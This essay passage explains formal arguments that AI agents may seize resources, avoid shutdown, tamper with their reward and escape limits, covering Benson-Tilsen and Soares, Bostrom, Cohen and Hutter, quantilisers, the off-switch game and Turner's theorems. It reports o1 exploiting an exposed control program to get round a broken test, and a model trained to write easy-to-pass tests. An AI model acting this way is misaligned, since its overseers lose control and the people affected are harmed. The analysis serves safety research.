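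Omohundro could accept much of this, since by his definition other things the agent values can counteract a drive. They disagree about how strong those other values would need to be and whether an AI would have them. A simple mathematical model gives a precise answer to the first question.

### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) studies when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. Other theorems, such as those in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), concern keeping options open. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as n regions. At each step, region i is in some state s_i, and the agent chooses an action a_i there. The action and the current state determine the region's next state, and regions never directly affect one another.

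The agent also has a pool of resources, which include anything that makes new actions possible, such as machines and techniques as well as fuel and metal. At each step it can assign parts of the pool to different regions, and what it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action may consume, return or produce resources, and unassigned resources stay in the pool. The agent can always do nothing in a region, which requires no resources.

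The agent's objective adds up a separate score for each region:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n).

The agent scores only the final state of the universe, and it picks a strategy that leads to the highest-scoring final state it can reach. It is indifferent to region i if U_i gives every state of that region the same score. Suppose people live in a region h to which the agent is indifferent. Nothing the agent does in h can change its score directly, so its only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere.

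A *null action* in region i produces no new resources, meaning that everything the agent gets back (R_i′) was already in what it assigned to the region (R_i). A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns everything it uses at every step and produces something new in at least one step. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with is a *free lunch*. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy for the other regions if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle.

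Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", because building them uses energy that they later replace. But their formal definition is stricter and requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if a single step is long enough to cover both building them and getting the energy back.

### The three theorems

**Theorem 1** shows that if an agent indifferent to region i has an optimal strategy, and the region contains a cheap lunch compatible with that strategy, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in the region. To see why, start with an optimal strategy that takes nothing from the region and add the cheap lunch. The lunch uses only idle resources and returns them, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. Since the region itself doesn't affect the score, the new strategy scores as well as the old one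 and is also optimal.

So under Theorem 1, an indifferent agent may take from the region or may equally well leave it alone. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so the result holds for free lunches whatever the agent values in the other regions.

**Theorem 2** breaks the tie. Let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without using anything from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would pay for a strategy b in the other regions, and that b scores more than u:

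U(b) > u.

Then every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i. Because the agent is indifferent to region i, the region adds the same constant, c, to every strategy's score. Taking the lunch and following b scores U(b) + c, while any strategy that takes nothing from the region scores at most u + c, which is lower.

**Theorem 3** covers an agent that does care about region i. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst scores that the region's states can receive. All optimal strategies still take a non-null action there if

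U(b) > u + Δ.

The agent loses at most Δ by taking the resources, which is the loss from moving the region from its best state to its worst. If the agent gains more than Δ elsewhere, taking the resources leaves it better off. Δ measures the offsetting loss that Thorstad's objection requires, and an agent may leave the region alone only if its Δ is at least as large as the gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from the region, not that it ruins the region. This is because a non-null action is any action that produces some new resource, so putting one solar panel on an empty roof would count.

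### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show how far an agent can go in taking resources. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can *burn* a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X and gaining one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In each region, it can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit per step. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's bits weighted separately.

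A small example has two regions of four bits each and an agent that starts with no energy. Region a begins at 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 point to the agent. People live in region h, which begins at 1111, and each 1 there is worth w points.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to get its energy from a. It burns two of a's bits and uses the energy to flip the other two, so a ends with two 1s and scores 2. If the agent burns all four bits of h, it has enough energy to flip every bit in a, which scores 4. If it burns only two bits of h, it needs to burn one bit of a and can flip the remaining three.

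| Bits burned in h | Points from a | Points from h | Total if w = 0.25 | Total if w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4w | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2w | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Burning one or three bits is never better than these options, because the agent needs two bits from h to produce one extra 1 in a. One replaces a bit of a that the agent would otherwise have burned, and the agent burns the other to flip that bit to 1.

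In the terms of Theorem 3, u is 2, U(b) is 4 and Δ is 4w. The theorem guarantees interference when 4 > 2 + 4w, which holds when w is below 0.5. When w is 0.25, the agent burns all of h, even though it places some value on every bit there. When w is 0.75, it leaves h untouched.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on what the energy is worth elsewhere. If each 1 in region a were worth 10 points, leaving h alone would score 20 + 4w and burning it would score 40, so the agent would burn h whenever w was below 5. People's safety in this world depends on whether the agent's concern for them outweighs the best other use of what they have. A weight that was high enough to protect them might become too low if the agent finds a more valuable use for energy.

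An indifferent agent can also run out of uses for energy. If region a began at 0011, the agent could complete it by burning two of h's bits, and would have no use for the other two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general result for regions of m bits each. If at least m bits in the other regions start at 0, every optimal strategy of an agent indifferent to h burns all of h's bits, or all but one. Without that condition, the agent might not have enough unfinished work elsewhere to use the energy.

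### Why caring about the region is not enough

In the example, the agent with w = 0.75 leaves h alone partly because h is already the way the agent likes it. Suppose instead that h begins at 0101, which is exactly what the people there want. The rest of the example stays the same. The best strategy now depends on w as follows.

| Weight on each 1 in h | Final state of h | Total score |
|---|---|---|
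| below 0.5 | XXXX | 4 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | X1X1 | 3 + 2w |
| above 1 | 1111 | 1 + 4w |

The residents' pattern, 0101, doesn't survive however much the agent cares about their region, h. When the agent cares little about h, it burns everything there. When it cares somewhat more, it keeps the 1s but burns the 0s, which are worth nothing to it. When it values h more than its own region, a, it spends energy from a to turn all of h into 1s.

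This last case isn't interference as the theorems define it. Flipping bits uses energy and produces none, so every action the agent takes in region h is null. An action is null if it gains the agent no resources from the region, even if it overwrites everything the residents value.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent would be unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and the agent pushes the world to an extreme. They assume this independence, which AI developers are trying to remove by training systems on human preferences. If developers succeeded completely, the agent would want 0101 as well. The example shows that if they succeeded only partly, and the agent valued something about the human region, the people in it might still not be protected.

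### How much the assumptions matter

The theorems apply only if the region contains a "cheap lunch", meaning a way for the agent to get back at least as many resources as it uses, and they don't prove that any real place does. If people can make their land or power stations hard enough to seize, the agent will use more resources than it gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think extraction from Earth would yield a net gain, because the biosphere is rich in energy and people already live on a surplus from it. But people get that surplus without the rest of humanity trying to stop them, so their success shows that the resources are worth having but is little evidence of how much an agent would use up in taking them by force.

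Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent has reason to take the resources here even if there are plenty elsewhere. An agent that can use both asteroids and farmland does best by taking both, unless taking the farmland uses more resources than it yields. They were replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply similarly to the objection that a powerful AI would trade with people. In their model, it trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

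Their reply to Tipler needs the qualification that a cheap lunch has to be compatible with the agent's other plans. If every machine the agent owns is doing better work in the asteroid belt, it has none to spare for Earth. In this model that would only delay the loss of people's farmland, because the agent has no deadline and can return for the land once its machines are free, though an agent with limited time might never come back.

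The model assumes that regions don't affect each other, which could make it either too pessimistic or too optimistic. People under attack in one region could damage what the agent has built in another, which would make taking their resources less attractive. But the model also leaves out harm that the agent could cause without acting in the human region or seizing its resources. For example, the agent's factories could heat or poison the air that people breathe.

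Because the agent's score depends only on the final state, the model also leaves out any concern for how that state comes about. An agent with Thorstad's scruples objects to robbing a bank even if nobody is worse off at the end. Such an agent might refuse a cheap lunch because taking it would be theft, and the model can't represent that refusal by putting a weight on the region's final state. Designers could try to build a machine with such scruples. The theorems don't show that the attempt would fail, but they offer no help with it.

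The model's agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this is intractable in any realistic environment, and that assuming it makes the agent more or less omniscient. Practical systems rely on approximations, so the model can't be used to predict when such a system would begin to take resources in dangerous ways. They still claim that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation would very probably do the same if it could work out how. That seems right for a system that does approximate a maximiser, but it leaves open how capable the system would have to be.

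It is also uncertain whether advanced AIs would resemble maximisers. Omohundro thought they would become maximisers by improving themselves. In his talk he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. A self-improving AI would have a reason to remove such flaws, and according to a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it maximises an expected score. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes maximisation in his own analysis but is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce it. Bostrom makes the related point that a clever bookmaker could exploit an agent's inconsistent beliefs, but an agent that never bets loses little by having them, and correcting them takes effort.

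Tarsney also thinks the theorems give only limited support to the general thesis, because they depend on specific rules about regions and how resources move between them. This is a fair criticism of how much we can conclude about the real world from the model. But the central comparison in Theorem 2 is much less specific, since it requires only that the agent can gain more from the resources than it loses by taking them. Changing the rules about regions would change when that condition holds, but an indifferent maximiser would still take the resources whenever it held.

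Rival agents are harder to add, because the model can include other agents only if the main agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions in the regions where they live. That may be adequate for a superintelligence dealing with people whose responses it can foresee, but it poorly describes two superintelligences competing for the same resources, each trying to anticipate the other. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can damage it or switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as a state of some region in which the agent permanently loses the ability to act. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such rules ad hoc and leave a better treatment to future work.

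## Whether a limited goal limits the demand for resources

A machine scored on the number of paperclips has a reason to keep acquiring metal, because each additional paperclip raises its score. The obvious fix is to set a fixed target. Suppose the machine scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Paperclips beyond the first million wouldn't raise the score, so it seems that the machine would make a million and stop.

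In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine built to make a million paperclips might carry on after making them. The philosopher John Danaher quotes the passage in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If the machine reasons carefully, it will never be completely certain that a million paperclips exist, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. Its expected score is the probability that it has succeeded, which always stays a little below 1. It can raise that probability by counting again, making spares or building better instruments, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it could have failed. He calls this kind of outcome *infrastructure profusion*.

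A smaller target does not limit a machine's demand for resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the same chapter, describes a machine that has to make only ten paperclips. Trying to become more certain that it has made ten is still better by its goal than doing nothing. Nearly all the resources go into increasing that certainty, and there is no natural limit to how much certainty the machine can gain.

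People don't behave this way, largely because they have other things to do. Someone who has counted the chairs for a wedding twice will move on to the flowers. A machine with several goals would also turn to its other goals before counting a third time, but once it had met them all, more checking would be the most useful thing left for it to do.

Bostrom's argument also assumes that the extra effort lowers the overall chance of failure. Suppose the machine estimates a one-in-a-trillion chance that it has miscounted. If seizing a power station carries a one-in-a-million risk of starting a fight in which its paperclips are destroyed, it does better to leave the power station alone. A machine with a fixed target therefore has a strong reason to avoid provoking people while they could still defeat it. A fixed target gives people much less protection from a machine that could overpower them at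 little risk to its paperclips, because it might count them among the remaining threats.

### Putting a price on effort

Suppose a machine that puts effort E into its task succeeds with probability 1 − 10^(−E). Each extra unit of effort makes failure ten times less likely, so the chance of failure is one in a million at E = 6 and one in a billion at E = 9. If the machine has no reason to limit its effort, more is always better and it never stops.

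Now charge the machine 10^(−6) points for each unit, so that its score is

1 − 10^(−E) − 10^(−6) × E.

The machine stops when the penalty for a little more effort equals the gain from it. That happens when ln(10) × 10^(−E) = 10^(−6), which gives an E of about 6.4 and leaves a chance of failure of about one in 2.3 million. Even this tiny penalty is enough to keep the machine's demand small, when it would otherwise be endless.

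How well a penalty on effort works depends on how quickly extra effort reduces the chance of failure. Suppose that doubling the effort E only halves that chance, so that the probability of success is 1 − 1/E for any E above 1. With a penalty of c per unit of effort, the machine now stops at E = 1/√c.

| Price per unit of effort | Stops at, if each unit makes failure ten times less likely | Stops at, if doubling effort halves failure |
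|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | about 3.4 | about 32 |
| 10^(−6) | about 6.4 | 1,000 |
| 10^(−12) | about 12.4 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | never | never |

Designers can get the penalty for effort badly wrong without much harm if effort pays off quickly, but if it pays off slowly, setting the penalty a million times too low makes the machine do a thousand times as much.

The penalty on effort also has to cover everything done on the machine's behalf. Suppose the machine can build a second machine that would make success almost certain, and the objective penalizes only the first machine's effort. If the first machine works alone, its best plan loses about 6.8 millionths of a point, counting both the effort and the remaining risk. If building the successor takes 2 units of effort, delegating loses only about 2 millionths. The first machine will therefore delegate, and the successor's effort will not be penalized.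 *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) includes this among several ways around a restriction: an agent can copy itself elsewhere, build successors or get people to act for it, and a limit tied to the agent's identity covers none of these.

Designers could try to penalize the machine for its successor's work too, but they would then need a rule for which later events count as the machine's doing. If the machine pays a factory to make wire, they would have to decide whether to count the factory's electricity, and whether to count the electricity used by a company that copies the factory. A narrow rule would miss some of the effects the machine causes, but a very broad one could keep the machine from doing anything.

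### When the goal is a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, software learns to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent trained this way would have a problem similar to that of Bostrom's paperclip machine, even if its operators always gave the right reward.

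Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the camera's reading as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits equally well with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test which is right by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, so the agent concludes that its reward is the number the camera sees.

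From then on, the agent tries to make sure the camera always sees a 1. The reward can't go above 1, so in one sense this is a limited goal. But asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce those risks a little further. Cohen and Hutter conclude that we would be competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that if we lost, there would be no energy left for things like growing food.

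The conclusion assumes that the agent plans over the long term, has no strong built-in belief about what its reward refers to, thinks the experiment worth the risk, and can gain enough power to defeat us. Cohen and Hutter find these assumptions plausible and invite other researchers to design agents that violate them. The assumption about built-in beliefs seems the most open to challenge, because an agent that learned about boxes and cameras from human writing might already have a firm view about which one its operators cared about. But that would help only if the agent also cared about what its operators cared about, since knowing what they meant doesn't give it a reason to act accordingly.

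### Accepting what is good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon used the word to describe how people often settle for an option that is good enough.

The simplest version of a limited goal sets a probability threshold, such as telling the machine to be 95 per cent sure of making a million paperclips. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the machine would reach 95 per cent in a way people would find sensible. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises a different worry, that the machine could never be sure that it was 95 per cent sure. This worry seems weaker, because a machine that stops when its own estimate reaches 95 per cent doesn't need a second estimate of whether the first is right. Bostrom's reply is harder to answer, because the threshold doesn't choose among the plans that meet it, which may include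 both buying wire and seizing a steelworks.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. Unless others punish maximisers, a maximiser will do at least as well as a satisficer in the same position. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, rewriting itself is easier than following the plan.

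A commenter gave Armstrong the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down for 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so she would average only 8.5. As a maximiser she would take the 10 and average 9, so she can meet her target by rewriting herself as one.

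Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and they are right. Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximiser is often an acceptable plan, but not that a satisficer would prefer it to other acceptable plans, so "want to" in the title is too strong. The objection is only partly reassuring, because a designer who relies on satisficing needs to know which acceptable plan the machine will pick. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky makes the same point about successors when he says that a very lazy person who could create hard-working genies might find that creating them was the laziest thing to do.

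The effect of a limit also depends on where the designers put it. An agent that needs its *expected number* of paperclips to reach 9 would accept one chance in 10^100 of getting 10^101 paperclips, because the average is 10. An agent that scores each outcome by the number of paperclips *up to 9* would refuse, because its expected score from that gamble is almost zero. But the second agent is still a maximiser, so it has Bostrom's reason to keep checking.

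Newer research tries to design agents that treat overshooting as a failure. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would be a bad successor for such an agent because it would make far too many paperclips. But a target for the average is a weak constraint. An even chance of making 0 or 20 paperclips meets a target of 10, and an even chance of saving or losing something much more important could meet a target in the same way. Designers therefore also have to control how widely the results can vary.

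### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline limits how long checking can go on. If only the paperclips that exist at midnight count, nothing the machine does after midnight can affect its score. An instruction to act "as soon as possible" sets no such limit. A machine told to fetch milk as soon as possible would fetch it first, and could then keep checking indefinitely that it was milk.

A deadline helps only if the machine can do little before it passes. One day may be short enough for a program that sends emails and orders wire, but not for Yudkowsky's million-times-faster mind, for which a day would amount to more than 2,700 years of thinking. The machine's goal also ends at the deadline, but the things it has built remain, so a factory it built at noon may still be running the next morning.

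Designers could instead discount later rewards. This slows a machine's expansion only if the discount rate exceeds the return on investment. Suppose a reward loses 10 per cent of its value with each month of delay. If the machine can put its resources into new factories and have 20 per cent more a month later, waiting multiplies its score by 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, so expansion is still worthwhile. The machine stops expanding only when growth falls below about 11 per cent a month. Bostrom's example of infrastructure profusion includes an AI with a discounted reward, which takes over all available resources anyway.

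A stricter design makes the machine *myopic*, meaning it pursues only rewards within a short episode. In one proposal, the computer is in a sealed room with its operator, and the episode ends as soon as the operator opens the door. The machine could not influence the outside world without ending the episode, after which nothing affects its score, so power outside the room would be useless to it. But this design also limits the machine to what it can do through one person in one room.

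Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a form of myopia on language models in *MONA*. They rewarded each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of whether it was a good step, so the model gained nothing by setting up a later payoff. In one experiment, the model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. The result is encouraging for preventing multi-step cheating, but the experiment didn't give the model a chance to accumulate resources. The method also discourages useful long-term plans if the overseer can't see their point.

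### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantiliser* (her spelling has a z) in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of a maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser gives up looking for the very best plan. It works in three steps:

1. Start with a collection of plans and a probability for each one, such as how likely a human trader would be to try it. This is the *base distribution*.
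2. Rank the plans by their expected score and keep the top fraction q, measured by probability.
3. Pick one of those plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If q is 1 per cent, then no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This gives a bound on harm, even if nobody has said what the harm might be. For any cost that can't be negative,

expected cost for the quantiliser ≤ expected cost in the base distribution ÷ q.

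For example, if one human plan in a million would cause a crash, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1 per cent of plans causes a crash at most once in 10,000 tries. The risk is that high only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1 per cent, as would happen if crashing the market were very profitable. A maximiser would then cause a crash every time.

The bound also applies to delegation. If a human trader would almost never build a dangerous successor, the quantiliser will build one at most 100 times as often. A penalty on effort does not guarantee any such limit.

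But the risk adds up over many decisions. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, a quantiliser that makes 10,000 independent decisions has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The bound is also useless when the base distribution is dangerous. If one plan in 100 is disastrous, multiplying by 100 allows a disaster every time. And if people would try a brilliant plan only once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser is very unlikely to find it unless q is tiny, and a tiny q makes the bound weak. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about several remedies, including quantilisation, myopia and imitating people.

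Developers do something similar when they sample several answers from a language model and keep the one that another model scores highest. With 100 samples, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be with one, so the same bound applies. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that the true quality of the chosen answer tends to rise and then fall as the number of samples grows, which supports Taylor's case for limiting the search. Safety still depends on the language model that supplies the samples, and nobody has shown that its dangerous answers are rare enough for the bound to keep the risk low.

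### Charging for side effects

Designers could also penalize an AI for changing the world, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected such penalties to be hard to make reliable. The two best-known versions illustrate the difficulty.

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, penalises a machine for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because no later action can restore it, while moving the vase incurs little because the machine can move it back. Since the penalty is for lost options, a machine that gathers resources without making other situations harder to reach may receive only a small penalty.

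*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), deals more directly with gathering resources. The designers choose a set of other goals, which can even be random, and the machine tracks how well it could achieve each of them. It loses points whenever an action raises or lowers that ability compared with doing nothing. Because resources help with most goals, as instrumental convergence predicts, gaining a lot of them brings a large penalty.

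For example, suppose the machine's score is its chance of success minus 0.1 for each point of average change in its abilities. Buying wire gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success and changes its abilities by 0.5, for a score of 0.999 − 0.05, or about 0.95. Seizing a power station makes success almost certain but changes its abilities by 30, for a score of about −2, so the machine buys the wire.

Both methods did well in small grid worlds, where a program moves around a few squares. A more capable machine might get around them by building an enormously powerful helper that didn't take its orders, so that its own abilities hardly changed. Comparing the world with what would have happened otherwise can also backfire. In one of Krakovna's tests, the program gets a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Under one version of the penalty, it then puts the vase back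 on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the program had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

In 2014, a commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. If the machine can't understand the second half of that instruction, the commenter asked, why assume that it understands the first? It was a good question, and it is even better now that language models can easily follow such an instruction. Bostrom answered that a machine can understand an instruction without having it as a goal. The suggestion therefore relies on the strong assumption that training has made the machine care about the whole instruction.

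### Being unsure what people want

Russell proposed a machine that would be unsure of its true objective and would treat people's reactions as evidence of what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple version.

A robot is considering a plan that it estimates has an 80 per cent chance of gaining a person 10 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing them 20 points. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the person switch it off, a person who knows what they want will allow the plan only when it is good, which makes the expected value 8. Proposing the plan has the highest expected value, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch working.

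That reason gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is good, asking is worth only 0.02 points more than going ahead, and a small delay could outweigh that gain. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have therefore objected that the robot's uncertainty may not last, and that once it has learned all it can from watching people, it has no further use for their corrections.

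A robot that has correctly learned what people want would not take the energy they live on. The danger is that it becomes confident but wrong. If every objective it considers possible leaves out something people need, more evidence will make it surer of whichever wrong objective fits best, and it may treat a person's protest as a mistake. Designers could give the robot a wider range of possible objectives, or have it assume that it has always missed something. It would then keep asking, but how often would depend on how much doubt the designers had built in. People also make mistakes about what they want, which gives even a well-designed robot some reason to overrule them.

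### Whether buyers want a machine that stops

Even if one of these designs worked, Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for it. He writes in the MIRI essay that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another one. An easily satisfied machine isn't the most profitable kind, and if one company stopped there, its competitors would carry on.

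Yudkowsky also thinks that persistence comes with ability. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a piece of software in a security test. The software failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 scanned the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy that printed the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems by noticing errors and trying other routes. Yudkowsky argues that there is no equally simple way to get a model that does this but gives up when the test is broken. He compares o1 to Stockfish, a chess program that defends every pawn without having any feelings about pawns.

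Stockfish also shows the weakness in the comparison. It plays chess relentlessly but never tries to get a faster computer, because its search covers only chess moves. A system can persist at a task without seeking more resources for it. Yudkowsky could reply that curing cancer, unlike chess, has no clear boundary, and o1 did go outside the software it was supposed to attack. But o1 did this to finish one exercise and stopped when it had the answer.

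Buyers also want systems that stay within their task. A company that asks an AI to cut its electricity bill doesn't want the AI to break into the power company, and would probably cancel the contract if it did. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that single-minded maximising also makes a system worse at its job. Such a system would exploit loopholes, and it would be less creative because it would ignore ideas that didn't contribute directly to its measure. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train for restraint. But they can respond only to overreach they notice, and a customer who gets a good result may not ask how the system obtained it.

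The same paper argues that a paperclip maximiser could never remove every possible obstacle to its plans, since nobody could even list them all, and concludes that such a machine is astronomically unlikely to end up ready to exterminate humanity. The premise is right, but it supports Bostrom's argument at least as much as it weakens it. In his argument, the machine keeps taking resources because it can never be completely sure of success.

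Yudkowsky has a further argument that doesn't depend on what buyers want. If training produces an objective with a hundred unplanned parts, he expects that at least one of them will always improve a little with "one more erg" of energy (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). Suppose that the parts add up and 99 of them are fully satisfied. The remaining part alone then determines what the machine does with the next unit of energy. This is a good reason not to rely on most of a machine's goals being limited. It is less convincing as a prediction, because one of the hundred parts might equally be a strong dislike of disturbing things. Yudkowsky argues that training is more likely to find objectives without limits because they are simpler. He doesn't measure this, and doing so would be hard without knowing how a trained system represents its goals.

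## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what critics say they leave out

It is hard to find out what objective a trained system has, so some researchers try to predict its behaviour without knowing. They consider every objective an agent could have in some environment and count how many make a given action the best one. The best-known results of this kind are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which the computer scientist Alexander Turner and four colleagues published in 2021. Turner's group wanted to show that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment and would appear even in agents with no instincts. They were responding to sceptics who had suggested that people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting human instincts onto them.

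### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent must wait for it. Turner and colleagues ask how many of the possible reward functions would make a particular action optimal, instead of choosing one reward function in advance.

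Suppose a robot is at a junction. One path leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a hallway, from which it can reach a workshop, a library or a garden and stay there for good. If the robot maximizes only its average reward over the long run, rewards along the way don't matter, and it heads for whichever of the four lasting outcomes has the highest reward. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, there is a three in four chance that the robot avoids shutdown.

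The symmetry argument reaches a similar result without assuming that the outcomes are equally likely to be best. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Whenever a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with the garden's produces another reward function that makes the garden best. So at least as many reward functions favour staying on as favour shutdown.

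In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", "most reward functions" means most of the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among states. Turner and colleagues prove only that at least as many of these rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown, and they count each rearrangement equally. They acknowledge that designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to find one that gives the agent no reason to seek power in harmful ways.

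By the same count, three robots in four settle somewhere other than the garden. Shutdown differs from the garden because it rules out every other outcome, while a robot can walk through the garden and leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who turns left into a ghost reaches the "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though very few resemble the game's actual score.

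The robot also has to be far-sighted. If γ is 0, it compares only the two possible next states, the hallway and shutdown. When rewards are random, each state is equally likely to have the higher reward, so half the robots choose shutdown.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. In symbols,

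Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. For a very far-sighted robot, the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. With n lasting outcomes to choose from, power is n/(n + 1). Going from one outcome to three adds 0.25, but going from 100 to 200 adds only about 0.005. An agent may therefore have a reason to keep more options open but gain very little from the extra ones. This bears on the claim that the demand for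 power has no natural stop, because even a small drawback to gaining more options could lead an agent that already has many to stop seeking them.

An optimal agent doesn't always seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest it is a detour, just as going to the airport is a detour if you're heading home, even though you can reach more places from there than from your own street.

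### From open options to other people's resources

A robot can avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around them, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results. They say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. Their definition of power measures what one agent can achieve and leaves out what others lose.

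The conjecture is plausible if resources let an agent reach a greater number of lasting outcomes and there aren't enough resources for everyone. But neither condition is part of the theorem, which, unlike Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, doesn't represent resources directly.

### Agents that are not optimal

No trained system acts optimally in a complicated world, so a theorem about optimal agents might not apply to any real machine. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. They assume instead that a decision procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

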